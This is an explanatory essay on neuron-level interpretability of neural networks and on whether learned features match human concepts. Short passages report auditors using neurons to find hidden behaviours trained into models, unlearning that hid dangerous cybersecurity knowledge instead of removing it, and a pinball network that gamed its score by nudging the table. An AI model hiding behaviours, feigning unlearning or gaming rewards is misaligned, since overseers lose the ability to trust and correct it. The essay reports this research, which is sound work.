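Some neurons still look polysemantic even with better designs and tools. Cammarata attributes most of these to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts by detecting one thing and then extends to related things. One neuron in a language model began by detecting the letters "iy", then also came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In a visual example from 雷峰网, a neuron for rapeseed flowers might extend to other yellow things, to round things, to dogs in flower fields, and eventually to broccoli. Someone who saw only the flowers and the broccoli would think the combination was random.

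The two accounts differ on how much one of a neuron's jobs reveals about its others. In Cammarata's description of superposition, a network could have combined its features in many almost equally good ways, so the combination it ended up with reveals almost nothing. Under recursive generalization, each new job is close to an old one, and a patient observer could make sense of all of them.

Finding such a chain in a finished network is not enough, because a long enough chain can connect any two things. Watching the network train gives better evidence. If neurons branch, a neuron should start detecting new things one at a time, each closely related to something it already detected. Cammarata says he has seen this wherever he has looked, including in retrained copies of the original InceptionV1, whose deep layers are still messy. Saphra urged researchers to gather this kind of evidence by watching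 structures form. So far, though, the evidence is mostly Cammarata's own observations, and he presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

The contrast with superposition is also less sharp than he suggests. In the toy model, A and B can both be recovered when they are active together because their arrows are neighbours, while A and C can't. Training therefore favours putting features that often occur together side by side, and related features often occur together. A network that relied on superposition could still have neurons that each respond to several related features.

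### The gated neuron and its two poles

The neurons in most current language models are slightly more complicated than the three-input neuron in the worked example. Each one computes two weighted sums and multiplies them:

activation = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

Here x is the list of numbers the neuron receives from the residual stream, and g and u are two lists of weights. The dot means multiplying each number in one list by its counterpart in the other and adding up the results. SiLU(z) = z ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ) is a smooth function similar to ReLU. It leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero, so g · x acts as a gate.

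Suppose g · x is 3. The gate is open, because SiLU(3) is about 2.86, so the activation is about 5.7 if u · x is 2 and about −5.7 if u · x is −2. If g · x is −3 instead, SiLU gives only −0.14, and the same two values of u · x give activations of about −0.28 and 0.28. A gated neuron's activation can thus be strongly positive or strongly negative, and researchers call these the neuron's positive and negative poles.

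In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons, even by its most generous measure. That year, an Anthropic rater scored the neurons of a small one-layer model, and the median score was 0 out of 14.

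Part of this rise depends on counting each neuron's two poles separately. A neuron with one job at each end counts as two clean poles, even if the jobs are unrelated. If the poles were independent, about 81% of neurons would have a single main job at each end, which still allows two jobs per neuron. Counting poles separately is reasonable because a neuron can't be at both ends at once, but it doesn't show that 90% of neurons have a single meaning.

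The estimate also depends on how weak an activation has to be before people ignore it. One neuron responds strongly to Donald Trump and weakly to MAGA hats and to people around him. Another responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines of the period. Whether these neurons represent one concept or several is partly a matter of taste, and Cammarata says that readers shouldn't rely too heavily on the number.

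Tools can also make a neuron's functions look less related than they are. An automated tool reported unrelated functions for the Titanic neuron, but in many of those cases the next word was "boat". The tool missed this because it looked only at the preceding words.

### What a neuron adds

Until recently, researchers usually called a neuron polysemantic because of what activated it. Shone and Dunlap, two researchers at Anthropic, looked as well at what the neuron does to the rest of the model. When a gated neuron is active, it adds

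activation × w

to the residual stream, where w is a fixed list of weights. The neuron can add more or less of w, or subtract it, but it can't add one thing for hemlock and another for computer code. Inputs that seem unrelated may therefore have the same effect.

One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta, responds to prompts about a password-cracking program and about the author of the fourth Gospel. This looks as arbitrary as cats and cars. But the program is called John the Ripper, and in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John". An automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention the name. (Its gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it does this by subtracting w.)

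Shone and Dunlap read each neuron's contribution with the Jacobian lens, a tool Anthropic's team uses to read concepts in a model's middle layers. They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of them, which addresses an old worry that each layer might represent concepts differently.

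These findings answer part of the objection to neurons. They suggest that many neurons that appear to mix concepts do so only in what activates them. But explaining why the John neuron became active still requires knowing about both the software and the Gospel. The 1% figure also depends on the lens, which gives its readings as tokens, as Ayonrinde and Lindsey mention. If a neuron contributes something that no word describes, the lens may miss it.

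Another objection to explaining models through their neurons was that models seem to spread each fact over many of them. Shone and Dunlap confirm this by showing that researchers usually have to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong. But these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so Shone and Dunlap conclude that a model can spread a fact over many neurons and still leave it readable.

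### Switching off the weak activations

In November, Goodfire published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion to Cammarata's essay. The paper describes three ways neurons could have turned out to be useless as units of explanation. Single neurons might rarely have identifiable roles, they might be strongly active on inputs too varied for any short description to cover, or people might be unable to describe them precisely enough to predict when they are active. The team tested all three possibilities on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its neurons belong to groups called experts, and a component called a router selects a few experts to use for each token.

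To test how many neurons matter for each token, researchers kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's selected experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by only 2.9%.

The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If a model starts with a loss of 2.0, its typical p is e⁻², or 13.5%. A 2.9% rise takes the loss to 2.058 and the typical p to 12.8%. The average would rise by the same amount if 99 predictions in 100 were unchanged and the loss on the hundredth rose by 5.8, which would make the correct token about 330 times less likely. Weak activations could therefore matter a great deal in unusual cases, even though the average change is small.

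In another experiment, the researchers examined how many roles each neuron has. They took many occasions on which a neuron was active, traced which earlier neurons had driven it and which later ones used its output, and grouped similar occasions into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. For instance, a neuron for Colorado has a rare additional mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

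Finally, the researchers had AI agents experiment on neurons and describe them in ordinary language. Given only a description, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also predict strong activations token by token. When the researchers switched a neuron off and substituted the predicted values, they repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. A model could also use the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

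The new texts are the most convincing of these results, because a wrong description would probably have failed to produce them. The 95% is less impressive, because most random passages have nothing to do with Colorado and even a vague label could separate them from passages that do. Even a low error rate also produces many false alarms when the thing to be detected is rare. If 1 passage in 1,000 strongly activates a neuron, a judge that is wrong 5% of the time in either direction will raise about 50 false alarms for every real case it finds.

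inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the 2.9% experiment on 23 open models and raised some doubts about the original figure. Besides the experts that the router selects, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that works on every token, and Goodfire's researchers had left it alone. Once inneratom-ai counted its neurons, the model was keeping about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together brought the share needed down to 12%. That is still a small minority, though in larger models the absolute number of neurons needed per token goes up even as the share goes down.

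The router may make neurons in a mixture-of-experts model look more selective than they are. A neuron in an expert that receives only tokens about cooking will look like a cooking neuron, however it would respond to other text. In two of these models, inneratom-ai ignored the router and grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method. The neurons looked almost as selective within these groups as within the router's, so the sorting seemed to account for much of their selectivity. This may not hold for the model that Goodfire studied, because its router's choices depend much less on which token it is handling, and inneratom-ai hasn't yet run the check on that model. A study of Cammarata's 90% estimate is under way.

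### Building circuits from neurons

Having few active neurons with good labels would be of limited use if researchers still needed autoencoder features to trace circuits. Months before Cammarata's essay, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared neurons with autoencoder features for this task in Llama 3.1 8B.

The researchers tested subject-verb agreement. Given the beginning of a sentence, such as "The parents", the model has to assign a higher probability to "are" than to "is". Other sentences include a distracting noun, as in "The secretaries near the cars", where the verb has to agree with "secretaries". Each sentence is paired with a version that switches the subject between singular and plural. For each of four sentence types, the researchers chose the circuit using 300 pairs and tested it on 40 others.

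To choose the neurons, they gave each one an attribution score:

attribution = (change in activation between the two sentences) × (effect of that activation on the answer)

The "answer" is how much higher the model scores the right verb than the wrong one. If a neuron's activation rises from 1 to 3 when "parent" becomes "parents", and each unit of activation raises the answer by 0.5, the neuron's attribution is 1. The researchers calculated these effects on a simplified version of the model, with the nonlinear steps and attention patterns fixed at their values for that sentence. They kept the neurons with the highest attributions.

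They tested the resulting circuits on the original model. In one test they replaced everything outside the circuit with its average activation, and in another they did the same to the circuit itself. The measure for the first test is

faithfulness = (answer from the circuit alone − baseline) ÷ (answer from the whole model − baseline)

where the baseline is the answer when every part has its average activation. Suppose the whole model's answer is 4 and the baseline is 0. A circuit that gives 3.8 by itself has a faithfulness of 0.95. If the answer without the circuit is 0.2, the same calculation gives 0.05, which the researchers call completeness. A perfect circuit would score 1 on faithfulness and, confusingly, 0 on completeness.

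Circuits of about 200 of the model's roughly 460,000 neurons came close to perfect on both measures. Circuits built from autoencoder features had to be about as large. An older scoring method had made neurons look somewhat worse than features, but the new one closed the gap. In *David Africa's Shortform*, Africa (2026) points out in a summary of Cammarata's essay that autoencoders mostly found copies of existing neurons, which would help explain why neurons and features did equally well.

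Arora and colleagues also repeated Anthropic's experiment on cities, states and capitals. They found small sets of neurons that represent the intermediate steps, such as getting from a city to its state, and could change the model's answer by adjusting those neurons. Because they used the model's own neurons, their circuits have no transcoder errors. But they fixed the attention patterns, which leaves a gap in the explanation, as it did in Anthropic's graphs.

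This is strong evidence that researchers can use neurons for work that many had thought required features, but it is weaker evidence against superposition in general. Almost every sentence has a singular or plural subject, and the toy model gives no reason to expect a network to pack something as common as grammatical number in with other features. States and capitals come up less often, so they are a better test, but other concepts are far rarer.

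Superposition could also occur in the residual stream rather than in the neurons. When Arora and colleagues described each MLP layer's output by the individual numbers it adds to the stream, instead of by the neurons that produced it, they needed circuits about 100 times larger. They suggest this is because the network's design doesn't favor those numbers as units of representation, as it does neurons. Their experiment doesn't test for superposition. But far more neurons add to the stream than it has numbers, so the lists of numbers they add can't all be at right angles to one another. The two stored numbers in Elhage and colleagues' toy model resemble the stream more than they resemble neurons, because they don't have a ReLU or a gate of their own. Cammarata could therefore be right that neurons are mostly clean, even if the toy model describes the stream well.

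### Readable neurons and explained behaviour

Some researchers were very enthusiastic about Cammarata's essay, and others thought it promised far too much. *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises an article in MIT Technology Review that quotes several of the sceptics. Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay was little more than a hunch and didn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that it overstates the field's progress. He estimates that researchers can explain less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models. Neel Nanda, whose team at DeepMind had already moved away from complete reverse-engineering, found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture significantly.

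Potts's complaint is somewhat weaker than it was in October, because the November studies supply many of the measurements the essay lacked. More measurements of the same kind would have a harder time answering the objections from Hilton and Nanda, which are about whether people can explain what a whole model does. Cammarata's evidence is mainly about whether people can say what a single neuron responds to, and a researcher could do that while making little progress on explaining the whole model.

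The 6502 chip is an extreme example. Each of its transistors is a switch whose function any engineer can describe, but Jonas and Kording still couldn't work out from their recordings how the chip runs Donkey Kong. Neurons are more promising than transistors because a label such as "Texas" carries much more information about the task than "switch" does. With a few such labels, researchers could follow the model from Dallas to Austin, but they had chosen a question that needs only a couple of steps. When thousands of readable neurons affect an answer, a list of their labels doesn't explain how the model produced it.

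Neurons are also only part of a language model. They belong to the MLP layers, so even perfect labels for all of them wouldn't show why an attention layer copied information from one word and not another. According to *Media Monitor*, Cammarata agrees that what he announced is not a full solution, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) praises the two Goodfire studies but argues that their value depends on which texts the researchers used. Neurons might be easy to describe on ordinary text and much harder to describe when a model has to work out a new pattern from its prompt, reads gibberish or meets an attempt to trick it into breaking its rules. Researchers want to look inside models largely because models sometimes do unexpected things in such unfamiliar situations. testingthewaters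 suggests that an explanation should let people predict more about what the model will do than they could from reading the prompt. A neuron for Colorado that becomes active when the prompt mentions Colorado doesn't meet that standard, but neurons for "rabbit" that become active before the model has written its rhyme would, if Anthropic's researchers could find them.

However, people can use readable neurons without explaining the whole model. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) picked neurons that seemed relevant to harmful text and used them as detectors, with no further training. The neurons generally detected it better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They were about as good as trained methods at steering what a model writes, and they helped an auditor find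 hidden behaviours that researchers had trained into models. Shone and Dunlap also used neurons to study models that other researchers had trained to forget dangerous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the training methods they examined appeared to have hidden the knowledge without removing it.

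## Do learned features match human concepts?

Nearly all the labels in the neuron studies name things people already had words for, such as Colorado, the Titanic or harmful text. But researchers who test for familiar concepts will mostly find familiar concepts. A network may also use properties of its input that nobody has noticed, and a researcher could isolate one of them perfectly and still have no word for it.

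### What it takes for a network to have a concept

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, examines the argument that because networks now do tasks that people do using concepts, they must have developed the same concepts and stored them in identifiable parts. He thinks machine-learning researchers accept this argument too easily.

He calls a concept human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. The set of human concepts therefore changes over time, and "smartphone" wasn't in it a hundred years ago.

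A network can accurately distinguish sweaters from shoes without using human concepts. It might use overall shape or cues that people also notice, such as shoelaces. But it might also use a fine texture that is typical of sweaters but that people ignore, or a background colour that happens to appear with sweaters in the training photographs. Networks evidently learn more than such coincidences, because engineers routinely adapt trained networks to related tasks with little new data.

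Networks learn some concepts that people recognise. Been Kim and colleagues developed a test for such concepts. Much like representation engineering, it finds a direction in the network's activations that separates images showing a concept from images that don't. They then check whether moving along that direction changes the network's answer. Using this test, they showed that a network used the colour red to recognise fire engines. Freiesleben points out that the direction may not represent the concept it is named after. If basketballs are the only orange things in the images, the "basketball" direction may represent orange instead. The test also can't discover an unfamiliar concept, because someone has to supply the examples.

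He concludes that networks probably learn both human and non-human concepts, and speculates that far more of the useful ones are non-human.

Freiesleben also concludes that networks don't keep human concepts in single units. He holds that part of a network represents a concept only if it is active when the concept applies and removing it takes away what the concept contributed to the answers. The most systematic evidence he considers comes from comparing the region of a photograph that activates a unit with the region where people see, say, an aeroplane. The score is the shared area divided by the total area the two regions cover. Even the best examples scored about 30%, so two regions of equal size would share a little less than half of each. The researchers counted anything above 4% as a match. In one network, up to 37 units matched "aeroplane". In a follow-up study, removing units lowered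 accuracy on particular classes by only about 8% on average.

The low scores were a good reason for doubt, but the removals are weaker evidence against human concepts than they look. If 37 units all represent aeroplanes, a network can lose a few of them without much harm. Newer evidence also comes closer to meeting Freiesleben's requirements. For example, removing the small circuits of neurons that Arora and colleagues identified took away nearly all of the model's ability to make verbs agree with their subjects. That weakens his case about single units, but not his claim that networks learn non-human concepts, which doesn't depend on where the network stores them.

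### Stand-ins for concepts

Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, doubts that networks have concepts, but thinks they have something that functions similarly. He adopts a modest definition of a concept as a fairly stable mental representation that its owner can revise and combine with others, and that explains what its owner can do. A dog that treats another dog sometimes as a hunting partner and sometimes as a threat may have concepts in this sense.

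A functional concept proxy plays the same causal role as a concept in some tasks, but not in every task where the concept would play it. Boge's main example is a network that generates pictures. Researchers found units that matched trees, and the more of these they switched off, the fewer trees appeared. So in generating pictures, the units worked as a concept of trees would. But the researchers also found units that produced greyish-violet smudges in pictures of bedrooms, and they improved the pictures by switching those units off. Boge argues that nobody with a concept of a bed would connect beds with violet smudges. He thinks the network had probably learned correlations among pixels, some of which people happen to find meaningful.

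A few bad units are weak evidence about the good ones, though, since people also pick up meaningless associations without losing their concepts. Boge says he is only urging caution. His proposal is useful for decoding networks because it treats a proxy as always relative to a set of tasks. A unit that deserves the label "tree" when the network draws landscapes may not deserve it for other tasks.

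He also describes SciNet, a network that predicted a swinging pendulum's position from its earlier positions. Its design forced it to compress those earlier positions into three numbers. One number tracked the pendulum's damping, another tracked the strength of the force pulling it back, and the third hardly varied. Nobody had given the network either quantity, but the researchers could recognise them only because they already knew which quantities to compare the numbers with.

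### The horse that really could count

Clever Hans was a horse that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof, but closer study showed that it was reacting to subtle cues from its trainer. Engineers use the name for networks that succeed by methods that won't keep working. Boge mentions one that got superhuman scores at a pinball video game without using the flippers, by nudging the virtual table so that the ball kept rolling over a high-scoring switch. A real pinball machine would have ended the game after a few such nudges.

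Boge worries more about the opposite case, which he calls the Actually Smart Hans problem. Suppose a network learns to use a feature that holds throughout a large and poorly understood body of scientific data. Its predictions are consistently excellent, but nobody has a concept of that feature, so scientists would have no way to build a theory from the network.

He thinks particle physics already comes close to this. In one study, a network learned to pick out simulated collisions that involved a hypothetical particle. The researchers then reweighted the data so that the particle's mass no longer distinguished those collisions from the others. In the simpler of two versions of the simulation, the network did no better than guessing, so its success must have depended on information about the mass. The researchers could run this test because physicists already had the concept of mass, and they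 wouldn't have known what to remove if the network had relied on a quantity nobody had thought of.

According to Boge, the problem is worse if networks have only proxies for concepts. We could perhaps learn real concepts from a network that has them, but a network with only proxies might produce explanations that sound like nonsense even when its predictions rest on something real.

### Patterns nobody can see

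The best-known evidence that networks use features people can't see comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. In a famous case, noise too faint to notice made a network label a panda as a gibbon. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that networks fail this way because they have learned something true about the images, whereas many researchers took such failures to be faults.

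A change to a photograph can be invisible and still have a large effect because it is spread over many numbers. The small photographs in the main experiment consist of 3,072 numbers each. Suppose a neuron multiplies each number by either 0.01 or −0.01 and adds the results. Shifting every number by 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 1, in whichever direction raises the total would increase it by 3,072 × 0.01 × 0.03, or about 0.92. Random shifts of the same size would mostly cancel out.

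The experiment had four steps:

1. Train a network to sort photographs into ten classes, such as dogs, cats and ships.
2. For each photograph, pick a class at random and alter the pixels slightly until the network gives that class as its answer.
3. Relabel the photograph with that class, so that a picture which still looks like a dog may now have the label "cat".
4. Train a new network on these photographs only, and test it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

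Most of the new labels look wrong to a person, and nobody could learn from them what a cat looks like. Yet the network trained on them classified about 63% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95% for normal training. In a harsher version, every dog got the same wrong label, every cat got another, and so on. A network that relied on what people see would have got nearly everything wrong, but this one got about 44% right.

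So the invisible patterns do help to identify cats, at least in that collection. It is harder to tell whether they are features of cats themselves, because the test photographs came from the same source as the training photographs. Boge reports that the philosopher Cameron Buckner distinguishes patterns inherent in the data from artefacts, which might come from how people took or processed the pictures. Either kind could have produced these results. Some people in experiments can guess which wrong label a network will give to an altered image, so not all such features are wholly alien to humans. Boge replies that those experiments covered only a selection of adversarial examples.

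### Elephant skin on a cat

People can see other features but give them much less weight. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues, 2018) used pictures in which shape and texture disagree, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. When people named either the shape or the texture, they named the shape about 96% of the time. For ResNet-50, a standard image network of the period, the figure was only 22%. The researchers then retrained the network on photographs repainted in the styles of different paintings, which made texture a poor guide to the object, and the figure rose to 81%.

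Later models are much closer to people. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues, 2023) reported 87% shape bias for a very large network. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2023) reported 99% for Imagen, an image generator adapted as a classifier. It is therefore out of date to say that networks in general rely on texture where people rely on shape. Texture bias came from a particular combination of design and training data, and a different combination can remove it.

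A high score on this test means that a network gives more weight to the outline of a cat than to the skin of an elephant when the two conflict. The network may still lack the human concept of a cat. Freiesleben cites evidence that when networks use shape, they tend to rely on local details, such as the curve of an ear, rather than the whole outline.

### Which one is the odd one out?

*Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025) compares people with the neural network VGG-16 without deciding beforehand which concepts to look for. It uses several million human judgments about which of three pictured objects is the odd one out, and infers the network's choices from how similar its activations are for the three objects.

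They then looked for the shortest list of properties, or dimensions, that would explain the choices. Each object gets a score on every dimension. The similarity s of two objects is the sum of the products of their scores, and the chance that someone pairs objects 1 and 2 and leaves out object 3 is

e^s₁₂ ÷ (e^s₁₂ + e^s₁₃ + e^s₂₃)

Suppose the only two dimensions are being a fruit and being round. For a person, a lemon scores 1.5 for being a fruit and 1 for being round, a tennis ball scores 0 and 1.5, and a banana scores 1.5 and 0. The similarity is 2.25 for the lemon and the banana, 1.5 for the lemon and the ball, and 0 for the ball and the banana. The formula gives a 63% chance that the person leaves out the ball. Now suppose a network scores both fruits only 0.5 for being a fruit and scores the lemon 1.5 for being round, with the other scores unchanged. The lemon and the ball become the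 most similar pair, and the network has an 81% chance of leaving out the banana.

Mahner and colleagues found that people and the network each needed about 70 dimensions. Both sets included dimensions related to meaning and to appearance, but meaning dominated in people and appearance in the network.

The researchers also found that a plausible label can be wrong, which is more troubling for anyone who decodes networks. Many of the network's dimensions looked easy to name, and standard interpretability tools seemed to confirm the names. But when the researchers directly compared a dimension that appeared to stand for animals with human judgements, they found that it left out many animals and included things that weren't animals. The usual practice of looking at the strongest examples would have missed this, because those were animals.

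VGG-16 is an old design, and it relied on texture about five times in six in the elephant-skin test, so the gap may be smaller in newer networks. The warning about names applies to any network, and to single neurons as well as dimensions. For example, the neuron that people once took for a detector of cats and cars also got its label from striking examples.

### Circles and curves

Sometimes a network represents a familiar concept, but in a form that no single word can describe. Most of the methods described so far assume that a feature is a direction, and that activations go further along it when more of the property is present. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) reports features that need at least two directions at once. In several language models, the activations for the days of the week lie roughly on a circle, in order,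 with Sunday next to Monday, and the months form a circle too.

If the days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle, neighbouring days are about 51 degrees apart. With Monday at (1, 0), Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday is at (0.62, −0.78). The first number is the same for Tuesday and Sunday, so the second is needed to tell them apart. Neither number has a meaning of its own, just as you can't read the time from only the height of a clock hand's tip.

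A circle is convenient for calculating with days of the week because going forward two days is always the same turn of about 103 degrees, even from Saturday to Monday, so the end of the week needs no special rule. The researchers asked models questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. When they moved the starting day to a different place on the circle, the answer tended to change to match, so the models were using the circle.

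The toy network that stored five features in two numbers also arranged them evenly around a point, so a ring alone doesn't prove that a network has learned something like a calendar. It makes no difference which of the toy network's features are neighbours if they are equally rare and independent of one another, whereas the days of the week have to stay in order for the arithmetic to work.

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) report a more elaborate shape in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They studied how the model decides where to end a line when it continues a text whose lines are all roughly the same width. The model receives tokens, not letters, so it has to work out how many characters the current line has, how wide the lines are, and whether the next word will fit. If the lines are 80 characters wide and the current one has 76, "cat" fits after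 a space but "elephant" doesn't.

As a line of text gets longer, the activations that represent its character count move along a curve that twists through about six directions of the residual stream. If they moved along a straight line, particular counts would be hard to detect, because a reading along any direction would always be highest at one end of the line. On a curve, a reading can be highest in the middle. Similarly, a reading along the direction for Wednesday is highest on Wednesday and lower on the days on either side. Giving every count its own direction would also work, but it would use far more of the residual stream.

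To detect the end of a line, attention heads (the units that make up an attention layer) turn the curve for the current character count so that it lines up with a similar curve for the line width, shifted by a few characters. The match is strongest when the line is nearly full. Several heads use different shifts, and together they give a good estimate of the space left. The researchers could also disrupt the counting by inserting "@@", a pair of symbols with a special role in some code listings. Some of the counting heads then attended to the symbols instead of the start of the line.

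A sparse autoencoder breaks such a curve into overlapping pieces, with one feature most active early in a line, another a little later, and so on. Each piece can have an accurate label, such as "about 40 characters into the line", but the labels together leave out the most important fact, that the pieces are neighbouring stretches of one curve. They also don't explain why turning the curve detects the end of the line. Similarly, seven correct labels from "Monday" to "Sunday" don't show that the model can count days by going round a circle.

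These features are hard to name but not especially hard to understand, because they can be read like a clock face. A reader needs a drawing of the shape, an explanation of what each position on it means, and a description of what later parts of the model do to it.

### AlphaZero's lessons for grandmasters

Chess is a good place to look for concepts that people lack, because machines play it better than anyone and people have studied it for centuries. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) tried to read human chess concepts, such as control of the centre, from the activations of a grandmaster-level network with 270 million weights. Accuracy reached 85% in the early layers but fell to between 50 and 65% in the deeper layers, which contribute more to the network's playing strength. They describe the deeper representations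 as alien. Another possibility is that the network has already used those concepts by the deeper layers and is comparing moves there, which a test for control of the centre wouldn't detect.

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) went further and tried to teach people concepts from AlphaZero. This DeepMind system learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games.

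To find a candidate concept, the researchers compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred in a position with lines it had considered and rejected. They looked for a direction in its activations that scored the preferred line higher than the rejected ones and used as few of the activations as possible. Most directions found this way are not useful, so they filtered them twice. First, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on example positions for each concept. They kept the concept only if the weaker version then chose better moves in new positions of the same kind. They also dropped any concept they could build about as easily from AlphaZero's activations on games between strong human players as from its activations on its own games.

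Four top grandmasters then each tried to solve a set of positions that illustrated several concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new positions for the same concepts. Nobody told them in words what the concepts were.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four players improved, but each set had only 12 or 16 positions, and the fourth player solved only one more position out of 16. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's, so the players may have learned the particular concepts or just got used to the kinds of moves AlphaZero plays. Four players are too few to show which.

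Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) reports that the players' comments suggested some explicit grasp of the ideas, but that it is hard to judge how complete it was. The players had made progress by de Regt's test, because they could find good moves in new positions without AlphaZero's enormous calculations. But a player can pass that test through trained intuition and still be unable to tell a pupil what to look for. Freiesleben's definition requires a person to communicate about a concept as well as use it, so AlphaZero's concepts may have only partly become human concepts by that standard.

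Even so, the study is the best reason to think that Boge's problem isn't hopeless, because people can still come to understand some features that are unfamiliar to them.

### New words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people who can learn a machine's concept but can't talk about it may just need a new word. They argue that familiar words make it easy to assume that the machine's concept matches a human one, and that a new word avoids this. A good new word would be general enough to reuse and precise enough to be informative.

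They also describe how to add such a word to a language model. They add a new token with its own list of numbers, then use gradient descent to adjust only that list, training on examples of the behaviour the word should stand for. The rest of the weights stay fixed, so the word can work only by drawing on abilities the model already has. They made one word that controls the length of the model's answers and another that makes its answers more varied.

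These words show that the method works, but they name concepts people already had words for, such as "short" and "varied". A more interesting test would be a word for something nobody had noticed. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) took a step towards that in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* by asking models to define the new words. They checked each definition by putting it into the prompt in place of the word and seeing whether the model's answers changed in the same way. Some definitions passed. They also found ordinary words that seem unrelated to the concept but affect the model much as the new word does. A person who read one of those words in a model's output would probably misunderstand it without noticing.

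### Physics without physicists

A missing concept matters more in science than in chess. Mario Krenn, a University of Tübingen researcher who works on AI for physics, expects that computers will probably soon produce solutions physicists can no longer understand. According to Newsroom America, he calls this the "dystopia of future science" and finds it unacceptable because the goal of physics is to understand everything from first principles.

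Spektrum's *KI entwirft Experimente, die kein Mensch mehr versteht* ("AI designs experiments that no human understands any more") describes what looks like an early case. An AI model found a better design for a gravitational-wave detector, an instrument that measures tiny ripples in space, but nobody understands why it works. This differs from SciNet and AlphaZero because the puzzle is the machine's answer rather than its weights. Even a researcher who had decoded every neuron in the model might not understand the detector.

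*On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022) argues that scientists wouldn't be satisfied with a hypothetical system even if it had a very large scientific impact, though some people would reply that physics needs only a better detector. Philosophers disagree about what would satisfy scientists. Carl Hempel thought that a feeling of understanding was merely a psychological by-product of science. Lord Kelvin's test was whether one could make a mechanical model of the subject, while Erwin Schrödinger wanted something he could visualise. De Regt and Dennis Dieks argued that understanding depends on context, including who is trying to understand. On their view, a solution that baffles today's physicists could make sense to people with different training, much as the grandmasters got better at positions they had failed to solve.

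The grandmasters, however, had puzzles to practise on and AlphaZero's moves to compare with their own. Newsroom America notes that science has no obvious equivalent, and that scientists would probably not be content with a skill they couldn't fully explain to their colleagues. Still, Krenn thinks new tools, perhaps based on AI, could break such solutions into manageable chunks, though that would help only if the solutions have parts that make sense separately.

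## How short can an accurate explanation be?

Each part of a network's solution can make sense separately, yet there can still be too many parts for anyone to follow. Researchers might one day label every neuron in a large model and have a list that takes months to read. Whether people can explain a network therefore depends partly on how much accuracy they have to give up to make the explanation short enough to use.

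Shortening an explanation loses detail, much as compressing a photograph does. The full trace of a calculation is perfectly accurate but takes 500 years to read, while "it predicts the next word" takes a second to read and is almost useless. Lillicrap and Kording doubted that a complete description could be short, but even if they are right, we don't know how quickly accuracy falls as a description gets shorter.

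### What "95% recovered" can mean

To measure accuracy, researchers often replace part of a model with an explained version of it, such as an autoencoder's approximation of the activations, and see how much worse the model gets at predicting text. They report the result as

share of loss recovered = 1 − (L_explained − L_model) ÷ (L_ablated − L_model)

L_model is the model's normal loss, L_explained is its loss with the explained version in place of the original part, and L_ablated is its loss with that part switched off. A perfect replacement scores 1, and one that is no better than switching the part off scores 0.

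Suppose the three losses are 2.0, 2.4 and 10. The score is 1 − 0.4 ÷ 8 = 0.95, so the explained version recovers 95% of the loss. This sounds as if only a few details were missing.

But a loss of 10 means that the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 1 in 22,000, and almost any working language model does far better. By the same formula, a smaller, unrelated model with a loss of 2.8 would "recover" 90%, although it explains nothing about the original. The score also depends on how badly the researchers damage the model for comparison. If switching the part off had raised the loss only to 5, the same explained version would have scored 87%.

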